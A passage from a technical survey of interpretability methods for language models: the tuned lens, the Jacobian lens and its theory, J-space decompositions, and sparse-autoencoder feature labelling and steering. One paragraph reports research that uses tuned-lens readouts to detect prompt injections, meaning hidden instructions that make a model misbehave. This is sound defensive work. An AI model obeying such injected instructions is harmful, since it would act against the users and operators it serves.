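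Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the lens uses early clues to predict what kind of token the answer will be, then gives the most likely token of that kind. If so, "red" at layer 38 may indicate little more than that the answer should be a colour. A useful check would be to try a matched question whose answer is a different colour. If the lens still gave "red" at that layer, its prediction would be based on the form of the question.

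The training objective makes this behaviour almost inevitable. If the model ends up practically certain of "red", the divergence is about $-\log_2 q_\ell(\text{red})$. A lens that splits its probability equally between "Mars" and "red" then has a loss of 1 bit, while one that gives "red" 99% has a loss of about 0.01 bits. So even if the activation clearly represents Mars, training penalises the lens for showing it.

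The readout does not show that the model had found the answer by layer 38, or that it found it without representing Mars. Better training would not solve the problem, because a lens that matches the output more closely gives "Mars" even less probability. An average derivative avoids the problem because it is not fitted to match the answer. By contrast, Gurnee and colleagues saw the same skipping in another of their readers, which they had fitted to recognise when the model is about to say a given word.

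Researchers still use the tuned lens to look for intermediate concepts. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) applies it to two-step questions, where the answer to the first step is an entity needed for the second. It counts the entity as found if its first token is among the lens's top 100 predictions at any layer, in either of two positions. This lenient rule makes some sense because the tuned lens pushes intermediate concepts down the list. But it gives an unrelated word many chances to qualify, so hits need to be compared with how often similar but irrelevant entities pass the same test. The study also uses a linear probe, which doesn't have the tuned lens's bias toward the model's output.

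### What the lens adds in early layers

Gurnee and colleagues found no meaningful content with any lens in roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, yet the tuned lens still predicts the model's output better than the logit lens there. To find out why, they compared the two lenses' vectors for each token, which depend only on the linear part of each lens. The average cosine similarity was about 0.9, so $A_\ell$ was changing very little. When they removed the bias $b_\ell$, the divergence between the two readouts fell almost to zero.

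The tuned lens's advantage in these layers comes from its bias, which is the same for every prompt. The bias can still improve predictions a good deal, for instance by making common words more likely.

Early activations are useful for prediction in at least some models. The least-squares maps of Yom Din and colleagues have no bias term, yet they matched GPT-2's final choice at least 28% of the time in early layers. A single fixed guess would match far less often, since even "the" makes up only 4 to 5% of ordinary text. The way the maps were trained may also have contributed to the Sonnet 4.5 result. *LatentLens* (2026), a study of how language models represent images, notes that the usual penalty on large weights pulls each map towards the identity.

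Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) claim in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* that models begin with a statistical guess and refine it later. They applied tuned lenses to four open models. In Pythia-6.9B, one of the ten most common tokens was the top prediction more than 75% of the time at the first layer, but only 33% of the time in the final output. These common tokens could be the model's first guess, or they could come from the lens's bias.

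Gupta and colleagues considered this objection and offered three replies:

- The average probability of common tokens in the readouts matches that in the final output. But a lens that ignored its input and always gave the model's average output would pass this test perfectly.
- Common words dominate only in early layers, although the training procedure is the same for all. But early layers are where a constant would matter most, because the activation has least to add.
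- They retrained the lens with the contribution of "the" to the loss cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most common top prediction in early layers. This is the best of the three arguments. Even so, a bias that raises other common words might raise "the" along with them.

Removing the bias, as Gurnee and colleagues did, would be a more direct test. Until someone does this on the same four models, the early preference for common words is weak evidence about the models themselves.

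### Tracking when a prediction settles

None of this matters much to someone who only wants to predict the output early. Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens did this best of the three lenses at every depth. Early prediction can save computation by letting the model stop once a prediction looks certain. Yom Din and colleagues tried this with their least-squares maps on a 24-layer GPT-2. At 95% agreement with the full model, they saved 3.3 layers on average, compared with 1.4 when they read the activations unchanged.

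The tuned lens can also show how a prediction develops. Belrose and colleagues defined a prompt's prediction depth as the number of layers after which the top prediction stops changing. They found that the later in training Pythia 12B settled on its answer to a question, the more layers it tended to need. The correlation was positive on all 11 tasks, ranging from 0.16 to 0.66, and was higher than with the logit lens on eight of them.

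Gupta and colleagues used the lens to study multiple-choice questions. The valid options rose to the top of the readout by the middle layers, and the model chose between them in later layers. They checked this with an experiment that doesn't involve the lens. They took an activation from a question about whether a text was positive or negative and transplanted it into an exam question with options A to D. The model still answered with a letter when the transplant was at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it was at a late one. The layer where the answers switched matched the lens in three of the four models. It did not in Llama3-8B, partly because "neutral", which was not an option, ranked high in the readout.

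This kind of check is useful because a prediction can settle in the lens before it settles in the model. *The Convergence Gap* (2026) argues that training models to follow instructions makes their predictions settle in later layers. The paper treats its tuned-lens curves as estimates and compares them with logit-lens results and with checks that don't depend on the final output.

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* uses the lens to test how accurate a model's early predictions are. It gives models sequences from an artificial random process whose correct next-token probabilities are known. The lens's readouts from early to middle layers are closer to these probabilities than the model's final output is. The lens could not have learned the correct probabilities from its training labels, which did not include them. The study suggests that later layers shift the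 prediction towards patterns learned from ordinary text, which don't suit the artificial process.

Changes in the readout from layer to layer can also reveal unusual inputs. Belrose and colleagues tested this with prompt injections, instructions hidden in the input to make a model misbehave. A standard outlier detector applied to the lens's predictions across layers separated normal prompts from attacks on Pythia 12B almost perfectly on five of nine tasks. A simpler method, based on how unusual the middle-layer activation was, did equally well on those five and worse than the lens on only one of the nine.

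The tuned lens is least useful where the model's output is a poor guide to its input. *LatentLens* trained tuned lenses on about 1.15 million activations at image positions. The share of interpretable readouts was 1.8 percentage points higher than with the logit lens in one combination of language model and image encoder, and lower in the other three. This is probably because training a language model to answer questions about images does not reward it for predicting a meaningful word after each image patch. The lens would then be learning to match an output that contains little information about the image.

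## Computing the average effect of an activation: the Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in July 2026. Like the tuned lens, it multiplies an activation by a fixed matrix for its layer, then applies the model's normalisation and unembedding. The J-lens matrix is the average derivative of late activations with respect to the activation at that layer. It is computed from the model's weights and some ordinary text, rather than trained to match an output.

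### From a small change to a readout

Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and let $h_{L,t'}$ be the last layer's activation at position $t'$, before the final normalisation. Adding a small vector $\delta$ to the first changes the second by approximately

$$\delta h_{L,t'} \approx \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\,\delta$$

Because attention carries information only forwards, this Jacobian is zero unless $t'$ is the same position as $t$ or a later one. A prompt of 128 tokens still leaves 8,256 pairs of positions at every layer, each with its own matrix. The lens combines them all into one:

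$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompts}}\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\sum_{t'\ge t}\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* describes the order of operations: sum over the late positions, average over the source positions, then average over prompts. Yan and colleagues write an average over $t'$ instead of a sum. If all prompts have the same length, the sum and a plain average over all pairs differ only by a constant factor, and the normalisation removes it. The readout is then

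$$\mathrm{JLens}_\ell(h) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h)\big)$$

The lens treats $J_\ell h$, the predicted effect of slightly strengthening $h$, as a last-layer activation and decodes it into words. At the target layer, $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, so the lens becomes the logit lens.

Since the normalisation divides every token's score by the same number, the ranking of tokens depends only on dot products. Let $w_v$ be token $v$'s row of the unembedding matrix, with the normalisation's learned gain already multiplied in. The lens then ranks tokens by $j_v^\top h$, where

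$$j_v = J_\ell^\top w_v$$

is the lens vector for token $v$. The lens vector for "spider" is the direction in which a small push would, on average, do most to raise the score of "spider" at the present position and later ones.

### What averaging keeps

Suppose we push the activation along the "spider" direction in each of a thousand texts. The push raises the score of "spider" by 1 in every text, but raises the score of "8" in only one, the spider prompt, where it rises by 5. The average effect is 1 for "spider" and 0.005 for "8". Averaging preserves the disposition to say "spider" because it is the same in every text, but almost erases the use of the concept for counting legs. Effects that are positive in some texts and negative in others also cancel out.

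This works only if the model stores a concept in the same direction from one text to the next. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a reason to expect this in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, a public review that Anthropic commissioned. Consider "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At the token "Jordan", a model retrieves facts about the man, including basketball and Chicago, before the text calls for any of them. Many later computations could use "basketball", and other basketball players should feed the same computations, so it is efficient to store the concept in a common direction. The example also explains why the sum runs over later positions, since "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word after "Jordan" but quite likely to appear further on. Nanda adds that when one circuit writes a concept for only one other circuit to read, they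 need not use the common direction. The lens may then fail to detect the concept.

What counts as a general disposition also depends on the texts used to fit the lens. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) fitted J-lenses to the same models on text in different languages. At one layer of Ministral-3-8B, an English lens and a Chinese lens gave different top tokens on every prompt, while two lenses fitted on different samples of the same language differed on at most 10% of prompts. On Qwen3.5-9B, an English lens and a German lens differed on up to 87% of prompts. The activations were identical in each comparison, so the language of the words in a readout is poor evidence of the language a model works in.

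The disagreement between the English and German lenses is partly superficial. He and colleagues broke the unembedding rows down into features that several tokens share, such as a feature for software defects that contributes to "bug" in its programming sense. At one layer, the same feature accounted for most of the score of both lenses' top tokens on 81% of prompts. The two lenses would therefore often show the same concept with different tokens, though on the other 19% of prompts, the text used to fit the lens might change more than the language.

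### Computing the matrix

Backpropagation, the procedure that computes derivatives during training, takes one late quantity and finds its derivative with respect to everything earlier in the model. *Anthropic's J-Lens*, a research engineer's analysis of the method's cost, explains how to use it to collect the matrix row by row:

1. Run the model on a prompt of ordinary text, typically 128 tokens long.
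2. Pick one coordinate $i$ of the target layer. Set the gradient to 1 for that coordinate at every valid target position, set it to 0 everywhere else, and run backpropagation.
3. At each earlier layer, average the resulting gradients over source positions. This gives row $i$ of the prompt's matrix for every layer at once.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every coordinate, which takes as many backward passes as an activation has entries.
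5. Do the same for the other prompts and average the matrices.

Placing the 1 at all target positions at once computes the sum over $t'$, so the 8,256 matrices don't have to be computed separately. If only the lens vector for "spider" is needed, the backward pass can start from $w_{\text{spider}}$ instead of a single coordinate. This requires one pass per prompt, while the full matrix requires thousands.

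Errors in the code are hard to notice. The documentation for *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, a set of lenses for an open model, records four wrong attempts that each gave plausible numbers. The mistakes were found only by comparing the output with a published lens. One likely mistake is to use the activation entering a layer instead of the one leaving it. The resulting lens has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with a correct one, so the difference could be mistaken for noise.

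Two lenses can look similar simply because every $J_\ell$ includes the identity matrix. The lens of a randomly initialised Olmo has a cosine similarity of 0.509 with the trained model's lens, but only 0.008 once the identity is subtracted.

### Fitting choices

**Target layer.** Nanda's team took derivatives of the penultimate layer's output, as do the Olmo lenses, whose target is layer 30 of 32, counting from 0. This leaves the last layer out of the derivative, so the readout makes the logit lens's assumption for that one step. The choice of target matters far more in looped transformers, which run the same layers several times. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports that a lens fitted to the final state of one such model, Ouro, produced only punctuation throughout the first three loops. When the target was the end of each loop instead, meaningful content appeared from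 the second loop onwards. The first lens missed this content because the derivatives faded before they reached the final state.

The first few tokens of a text often have abnormally large activations and attract attention from positions throughout the text, regardless of their content. Nanda's team therefore left out the first four positions, and *Anthropic's J-Lens* left out the first sixteen. *J-Lens*, which reports a failed replication on GPT-2, compared skipping 0, 16 and 32 positions and found that skipping improved the lens's median rank in early layers by up to 20 times. Models that take images need a further adjustment because image tokens can greatly outnumber text tokens. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* gives image, text and formatting tokens equal total weight as sources and counts only effects on text positions.

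**Present or future effects.** A lens can use only the derivative from each position to itself, which measures the effect on the next token, or it can also include the effects on later positions. Nanda reports that in Gurnee and colleagues' tests the next-token version beat the logit lens only slightly, so most of the J-lens's advantage came from later positions. Yan and colleagues got a more mixed result on Qwen3-8B, an open model. They counted the combinations of layer and position at which a known intermediate concept was in the lens's top ten. Over six kinds of task, the full lens averaged 18.7, the same-position part alone 17.1, and the later-position part alone 15.0. On questions that chain two facts, the later-position part alone did as well as the full lens, with 16.8 against 16.6. On arithmetic with an order of operations, dropping the same-position part cut the count from 12.8 to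 6.2. These results suggest that a lens for general use should keep both parts.

**Frozen attention.** A small push can change an attention head's value vectors $v_i$, its weights $a_i$, or both. By the product rule, the change in the head's output is

$$\sum_i a_i\,\mathrm{d}v_i + \sum_i v_i\,\mathrm{d}a_i$$

Freezing the attention pattern treats the attention weights as constants, which drops the second sum. The lens then follows content along the routes attention took on the fitting texts and misses any concept that works by redirecting attention. A reader's comment under Nanda's review describes a version, tried on Qwen 3 14B and Gemma 3 12B, that also freezes the other nonlinear steps, making the whole computation on one prompt exactly linear. The resulting matrix reproduces the output perfectly, but it is not the true derivative, so it can't be trusted to predict the effect of a change.

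Taking the median of each matrix entry over prompts, instead of the mean, would make the lens less sensitive to a few prompts with very large derivatives. But it would also discard strong effects that occur in fewer than half of the prompts, and unlike the mean, it would depend on the coordinates chosen for the activation space. Yan and colleagues' results on position pairs, discussed below, suggest that the rare strong effects are worth keeping.

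**Number of prompts.** Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 prompts. According to Nanda, their comparisons show that 10 prompts of 128 tokens are almost as good, and that even a single prompt gives a respectable lens. *Anthropic's J-Lens* found that the error of the matrix falls with the square root of the number of prompts, so going from 10 to 1,000 should make it ten times smaller. The readouts hardly improve, which suggests that noise in the average is not the main problem in the layers where the lens works. For Olmo, lenses from two separate sets of 25 prompts had a cosine similarity of 0.987.

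Estimates for early layers are noisier. On GPT-2 medium, layer 4 had about four times the error of layer 20, so it would need about sixteen times as many prompts to reach the same precision.

### What it costs

Fitting the lens takes one backward pass per prompt for each entry in an activation. It needs little text. Ten prompts come to 1,280 tokens, whereas Belrose and colleagues trained the tuned lens on about 66 million. Computing time depends on the size of the model. Nanda's main replication used Qwen 3.6 27B with 25 prompts, and a coding agent with access to the paper did the programming fairly well. The team also fitted a lens to the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B to see how the method scales. *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)* documents a lens for Inkling, a large open model from the company Thinking Machines.

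| Model | Prompts | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters) | 100 | One L4 GPU | 40 minutes |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 4 | Eight H200 GPUs | About an hour |
| Inkling | 250 | Sixteen H200 GPUs | 18.6 hours |

At the rate in the second row, 25 prompts would take about six hours and 1,000 prompts more than ten days. Nanda checked the four-prompt lens only lightly, but it seemed to do reasonably well. For most purposes, the four-prompt lens is the sensible place to start.

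The compute needed to use a finished lens depends on how many tokens it scores. On GPT-2 medium, scoring the whole vocabulary at one layer adds 17% to the compute needed to run the model. Scoring a watch list of 1,000 words at five layers adds less than 2%, because it needs only a dot product with each word's lens vector. *Anthropic's J-Lens* warns against applying a softmax to such a list. The softmax would force the probabilities of the listed words to sum to one, so a word such as "bomb" or "poison" would look alarmingly likely even when the user has asked about the weather.

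### Why a derivative and a regression differ

The tuned lens and the J-lens both replace the rest of the model with a linear map, but on the Mars question the tuned lens gives "red" and the J-lens gives "Mars". Nanda explains the difference by what each map estimates. The tuned lens is fitted by regression, so it estimates what the last layer usually contains when the current activation contains, say, "basketball", including every conclusion that later layers normally draw from it. The J-lens uses a derivative, so it estimates what would change if the activation contained very slightly more of "basketball". A change that small can't switch any later nonlinear step on or off, so the readout leaves out the conclusions that depend on those steps.

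A theorem that Yan and colleagues published in August 2026 seems to contradict this. Let $y = f(h)$ be the late activation, averaged over positions, as a function of the early one. The slope of the best linear prediction of $y$ from $h$, in the sense of least squares, is

$$W^* = \mathrm{Cov}(y,h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

For any smooth density $p(h)$ and an $f$ that doesn't grow too fast, integration by parts turns an average of slopes into an average of values:

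$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = -\mathbb{E}\big[f(h)\,\nabla\log p(h)^\top\big]$$

If $h$ is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, then $\nabla\log p(h) = -\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)$. Substituting this gives $\mathbb{E}[f(h)(h-\mu)^\top]\,\Sigma^{-1}$, which is $W^*$. So for Gaussian activations the average Jacobian and the regression slope are the same matrix, however nonlinear the model is, and Nanda's distinction would not apply.

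Both arguments are correct, and a feature with one number shows how they fit together. Let $s$ be 1 when "spider" is present in an activation and 0 when it is not, with each equally likely. A later layer computes "eight" from it with a steep switch:

$$g(s) = \sigma\big(20(s-0.5)\big)$$

The switch is fully off at $s=0$ and fully on at $s=1$. The slope at both points is about 0.0009, so that is also the average derivative. The regression line runs from $g(0)\approx 0$ to $g(1)\approx 1$, so its slope is about 1. If $s$ is instead Gaussian with the same mean, 0.5, and the same variance, 0.25, about 23% of its values fall between 0.35 and 0.65, where $g$ rises from roughly 5% to 95% and its slope reaches 5. These values raise the average derivative to 0.79, and the regression slope falls to the same value.

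| Distribution of $s$ | Average derivative | Regression slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1, equally often | 0.001 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian, same mean and variance | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The residual stream also carries $s$ itself to the last layer with a slope of 1. In the on-or-off case, the derivative therefore gives "spider" a weight of 1 and "eight" a weight of 0.001, while the regression gives both a weight of 1. Nanda describes this behaviour, which depends on the feature rarely taking values in the middle of the switch. In the Gaussian case, both methods would give "eight" a substantial weight.

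In the same example, removing "spider" altogether, from $s=1$ to $s=0$, lowers "eight" by almost exactly 1. The regression slope predicts this drop correctly. The derivative gives a cleaner reading but underestimates the drop by a factor of about a thousand, so a low J-lens score for "eight" is not evidence that the answer is independent of "spider".

How far real activations are from Gaussian has to be measured. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) objects that the Gaussian case has little bearing on transformers, whose activations have heavy tails and a few entries orders of magnitude larger than the rest.

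There is a second reason why the two can differ, which applies even to Gaussian activations. The theorem treats $h$ as the only input to $f$, but late activations also depend on other positions. Call the activations there $c$. If $h$ and $c$ are jointly Gaussian, the same integration by parts gives

$$W^* = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial c}\right]\mathrm{Cov}(c,h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

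The last term is ordinary confounding. If "webs" at an earlier position makes both "spider" at the current position and "silk" later more likely, the regression attributes part of the effect of "webs" on "silk" to "spider". The derivative avoids this error because it holds the earlier position fixed.

Unlike a regression, the J-lens has no constant term. It multiplies the whole activation by $J_\ell$, including the part that is the same for every input. This seems to do little harm for text just before the answer. For images, *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* found that the same uninformative tokens topped the list whatever the photograph showed, and the object's name ranked below them. The paper therefore subtracts the average activation over a set of reference photographs before applying the lens.

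### Errors by layer and by position

Yan and colleagues take the regression map $W^*$ as the ideal and separate two errors in the lens. The first is curvature, which no linear map can reproduce. The second is the gap between the average Jacobian and $W^*$, which arises because activations aren't Gaussian. On Qwen3-8B, both errors shrink as the source layer approaches the target, and so does the measured total error. This may explain why early readouts are noisy, since a single matrix has to approximate the dozens of nonlinear layers between the source and the target.

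The trend is more trustworthy than the sizes, because the paper adds the square of the first error, which is in predicted activations, to the square of the second, which is in slopes. The slope error should first be multiplied by the spread of the activations in each direction. The regression is also not an ideal standard for reading intermediate concepts. In the spider example, part of what counts here as an error keeps "eight" out of the readout.

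The same paper measures how much each pair of positions contributes to the average by the squared size of its Jacobian. The J-lens averages over thousands of pairs, but a small share of them accounts for most of the total, increasingly so in later layers. These strong pairs form two patterns. Some are links between a position and itself or its near neighbours, through which the model prepares the next few tokens. Others involve a few positions that either influence many later ones or are influenced by many earlier ones.

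If the weak pairs are mainly noise, leaving them out should help. Yan and colleagues built lenses from the strongest 20% of pairs, and the average count of places where the intermediate concept appeared rose from 18.7 to 22.1. With only the strongest 1%, it fell to 16.5, so keeping too few pairs can make the lens worse. The improvement was largest for multilingual prompts and absent for questions that chain two facts, where the count changed from 16.6 to 16.4. These figures come from one model and one set of 200 fitting texts, and they don't measure how often an irrelevant concept would have reached the top ten of the filtered lens. Yan and colleagues describe the paper as work in progress.

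### Which hidden variables the lens finds

An average of Jacobians need not resemble any Jacobian that goes into it. Ostrow and colleagues checked this in four open language models and found that the average amplified and shrank directions quite differently from the individual matrices. Their theory, from October 2026, works out which directions survive. For a push along a unit vector $v$, the strength of the lens's response is exactly a product of three quantities:

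$$\|J_\ell v\| = a(v)\;\rho_\tau(v)\;\rho_c(v)$$

The first, $a$, is the average size of the effect on late activations. The lag coherence $\rho_\tau$ measures how consistently the effect points the same way at successive token positions, and the context coherence $\rho_c$ measures how consistently it does so in different texts. Both coherences lie between 0 and 1. A push that moved late activations by +1 and −1 at alternating positions would have a large $a$ but a $\rho_\tau$ of zero, and the lens would not respond to it.

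A document's topic has high lag coherence because it affects every later word in much the same way, while a word's grammatical type has low lag coherence. Context coherence is low for anything whose meaning the surrounding text can change, for example through an announcement that today is opposite day.

Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory on two-layer transformers trained to predict artificial sequences. Three hidden variables generated each sequence, each moving around its own ring of states, so the experimenters could set the three quantities separately. When the variables differed in persistence, with a 0.8, 0.9 or 0.95 probability of continuing undisturbed at each step, the lens ranked them in that order. When they differed in how fast they moved around the ring, the lens ranked the stationary one first and the fastest last, in every training run at the first layer and in all but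 one at the second. Variation between contexts also gave the predicted order, though less cleanly. Some lens directions matched other variables, such as whether the current token revealed the hidden states.

This is good evidence for the theory in models small enough to control, but nobody has yet run the equivalent test on a large language model. The theory also suggests why the readout might miss a variable that the model tracks. Gurnee and colleagues' model tracked the count of characters in a line, yet no numbers appeared in the readout. The count changes with every token, so it may well have low lag coherence. For such variables, Ostrow and colleagues propose a family of lenses that multiply the derivative at a distance of $\tau$ tokens by $e^{-i\omega\tau}$ before averaging. Setting $\omega$ to zero gives the ordinary lens, and other values favour effects that alternate at a particular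 rate. In the artificial task, these lenses picked out the faster variables as intended.

### J-space

A vocabulary has many more tokens than an activation has entries, so the lens vectors together can usually reproduce any activation at all, in countless ways. Saying that an activation is a combination of lens vectors is therefore empty until one limits the combinations. Gurnee and colleagues allow only a few vectors at a time and no negative weights. The J-space of a layer is the set

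$$\Big\{\sum_v a_v\,j_v \;:\; a_v \ge 0,\ \text{at most } k \text{ of the } a_v \text{ non-zero}\Big\}$$

with $k$ usually no more than 25. The J-space component of an activation is the nearest point in this set, which in practice a sparse-decomposition algorithm finds approximately, and the rest of the activation is its non-J-space component. Despite the name, the set is not a space in the usual mathematical sense. Adding two of its members can give a vector that needs 50 tokens, and reversing a member's sign generally takes it out of the set.

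The limit of 25 comes from a measurement in *J-Space*. Gurnee and colleagues added lens vectors one at a time until the next one improved the reconstruction by less than a random direction would. In the middle layers, the median activation reached that point at around 25 vectors. By then, the lens vectors explained at most about 10% of the activations' variance beyond what random directions explained. Most of the variation between activations therefore lies outside the J-space, in grammar, bookkeeping about individual tokens and other information the lens vectors don't capture.

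A component can account for a small share of the variance and still be important. Ostrow and colleagues prove that the directions an average Jacobian selects can account for arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much of the variance, because they are selected by their effects, regardless of variance. Determining whether the J-space component matters more than the remainder requires an intervention.

Nanda's review distinguishes the J-space from the working memory it is meant to approximate, where the model stores intermediate results for many later computations to use. The review accepts that such a memory exists and treats the J-space as a noisy estimate of it. Some of the noise comes from near-duplicates in the vocabulary. "Spider", "spiders" and their translations have similar lens vectors, and an algorithm limited to 25 vectors has to choose among them more or less arbitrarily. The particular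 token in a decomposition therefore deserves less weight than the group of similar tokens it belongs to.

### Limits of the lens

The lens can only produce readouts in single tokens. In the Qwen3-VL vocabulary, "bicycle" is one token when preceded by a space, but otherwise it is split into "b" and "icycle". Many models split numbers into digits, so an intermediate result of twenty-two has no lens vector of its own. The problem is worse for larger units of meaning, and several groups have built extensions that handle phrases. Some phrases do have their own tokens. Qwen has single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does this mean", and Nanda's team found several of them in the readouts of ambiguous sentences, such as at the end of a line that could be either prose or verse. The lens could not have shown this with an English-only vocabulary, even if the model represented the same thing.

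A lens score is also a first-order estimate for an average text. Nanda expects the resulting errors to matter more for interventions than for reading, because removing a lens vector removes only part of the concept, and strengthening the intervention to compensate also amplifies any error in the vector.

More prompts would not fix the noisy readouts in roughly the first third of the layers, because they reduce sampling error but not the error from curvature. Small models may need a correction in later layers too. On GPT-2 medium, *Anthropic's J-Lens* found that the raw lens predicted the next token less faithfully than the logit lens, because its strongest directions favoured punctuation and grammatical words. Adding a multiple of the identity, $J_\ell + \lambda I$, improved the lens at every layer, and at layer 12 it scored 0.294 against the logit lens's 0.275. Since a large $\lambda$ turns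 the J-lens back into the logit lens, only the gain at layer 12 is evidence that the derivative helps, and the lens is not intended for next-token prediction.

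## Reading learned features and producing descriptions in sentences

A lens describes a whole activation as a list of single tokens. Two other methods give richer descriptions. One splits the activation into learned features and labels each of them, and the other describes the activation in sentences. Both methods, like lenses, involve a choice between describing what an activation contains and describing what it does later in the model.

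### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, write the calculation with two vectors for each dictionary entry $i$:

$$a_i = f(k_i^\top h), \qquad h \approx \sum_i a_i v_i$$

The key vector $k_i$ determines how active the entry is on a given input, and the function $f$ sets this activity to zero for most entries. The value vector $v_i$ is what the entry contributes to the sum. The two vectors together make up a feature. One SAE for GPT-2 small has about 32,000 features for 768-dimensional activations. A feature for spiders would ideally be active only when the text is about spiders, but it comes without a name, so someone has to label it.

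SAE training rewards reconstructing the activation accurately from few active features, so its target is the activation's content. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) proposes a target based on downstream effect instead. It fits the last layer's features to the model's output distribution, then works backwards, training each earlier layer's features to predict those of the next layer.

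### Labels from inputs and labels from outputs

The usual way to label a feature is to collect the texts on which it is most active and ask a language model what they have in common. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compares this with two methods based on outputs. Vocabulary projection applies the logit lens to $v_i$, which captures only the feature's direct effect, and gives the labelling model the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. Token change captures the total effect of an intervention. It sets the feature to a high value on 32 random snippets and gives the labelling model the tokens whose logits changed most.

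One of their features is active on text about business and competition but promotes words about war. A label based only on the feature's inputs or only on its outputs would be misleading, but together they suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

The researchers tested each label in two ways. For the input test, a language model read the label and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. For the output test, the researchers steered the model under study with the feature and with two random features, and a judge had to pick out the texts that matched the label. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

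Labels from activating texts generally did better on the input test and worse on the output test, with gaps of up to 15 to 30 points. Combining all three kinds of evidence usually beat any one of them on both tests. The input test is lenient because any difference in the right direction counts as a pass, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the output test as fairly noisy. They also compared by hand 100 pairs of labels that had passed both tests. In 13% of the pairs, the input label and the output label had no clear relation, so passing both tests doesn't guarantee a complete description.

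Output-based labels can also help researchers find inputs that activate "dead" features, which are never active on the texts researchers have tried. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the labels, and the tokens they were based on, to make 1,600 prompts for each of 1,850 such features. In the residual stream, 62% of the features were activated by at least one of their prompts, compared with only 9% in MLP layers. In 73% of the successes, the prompt was a start-of-text marker followed by a single token. Activations are abnormally large near the start of a text, which may have contributed to these successes. Trying the same number of random tokens would show how much the labels helped.

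Some recent work uses both kinds of evidence from the start. The labelling prompt in *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) includes activating texts and logit lens tokens, with a warning that the tokens can be noisy.

### Choosing features that steer

The difference matters most to people who want to change a model's behaviour. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave each feature two scores based on its top 20 logit lens tokens. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are in this list. For the output score, they strengthened the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured how probable the best-ranked token from the list became.

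In two Gemma-2 models, features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores, and features in the last third tended to have high output scores. Few features scored high on both. A layer 8 feature active on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Steering strongly with it made the model repeat "school", as if "primary" had just appeared in the text. Another feature, whose top logit lens token was "contact", made the model write "lenses". Each feature represents a word in the input and promotes what usually follows it.

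Keeping only features with high output scores raised the average number of listed tokens in the steered text from about 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. Some increase is expected because the output score depends on the same tokens. AxBench, a steering benchmark, is a better test because it uses a language model to judge whether the text expresses the concept, reads well and follows the instructions.

On AxBench, filtering raised the average steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 for features from layer 20, and from 0.387 to 0.470 for features from layer 31. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, but they compare against AxBench's published SAE scores of 0.191 and 0.140, which were lower than the unfiltered averages in their own experiments. The filtered average also leaves out concepts whose features failed the filter, while the averages for competing methods include every concept. Asking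 for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07. The results support using the output score to discard poor features, but they don't show that SAEs steer as well as the alternatives on any given concept.

Later studies also found that a feature's activity is a poor guide to its usefulness for steering. According to *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026), choosing the features that correlate best with a behaviour is not the best way to produce it. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) found that the arrangement of features' value vectors partly predicts how strongly one must steer with each feature. The AUROC ranged from 0.61 to 0.82, depending on the setting. The method doesn't require running the model, but it worked less well in deep layers.

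### Effects through later layers

Query Lens extends output-based labels to effects that pass through later layers. The effect of slightly strengthening feature $i$ at layer $\ell$ on the logits $y$ is

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_i} = W_U\left[\prod_{k>\ell}\big(I + J_{\mathrm{MLP}}^k\big)\big(I + J_{\mathrm{Attn}}^k\big)\right]v_i$$

where each $J$ is the Jacobian of one later block. Multiplying out the product gives one term for every path from the feature to the output. A feature at layer 6 of the 12-layer GPT-2 small has twelve later blocks ahead of it, which makes 4,096 terms. The term $I$ is the direct effect that the logit lens measures, and the other 4,095 make up the indirect effect.

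The bracket contains the same kind of derivative that the J-lens uses, applied to a feature's value vector instead of a whole activation. A second version of Query Lens works backwards from the key vector to find which input tokens would activate the feature.

Lee and colleagues tested the output version by forcing each feature to a range of values after 100 neutral openings such as "Findings show that". They identified the 25 tokens that rose most in rank, then calculated what percentage of them were in each method's top 25. In the table below, clamping means forcing the feature to one fixed value and measuring the change in logits.

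| Model | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Clamping, best of three values | Query Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12.6 | 12.0 | 13.6 | 15.2 |
| Gemma-3-270M | 6.1 | 5.4 | 9.7 | 10.6 |
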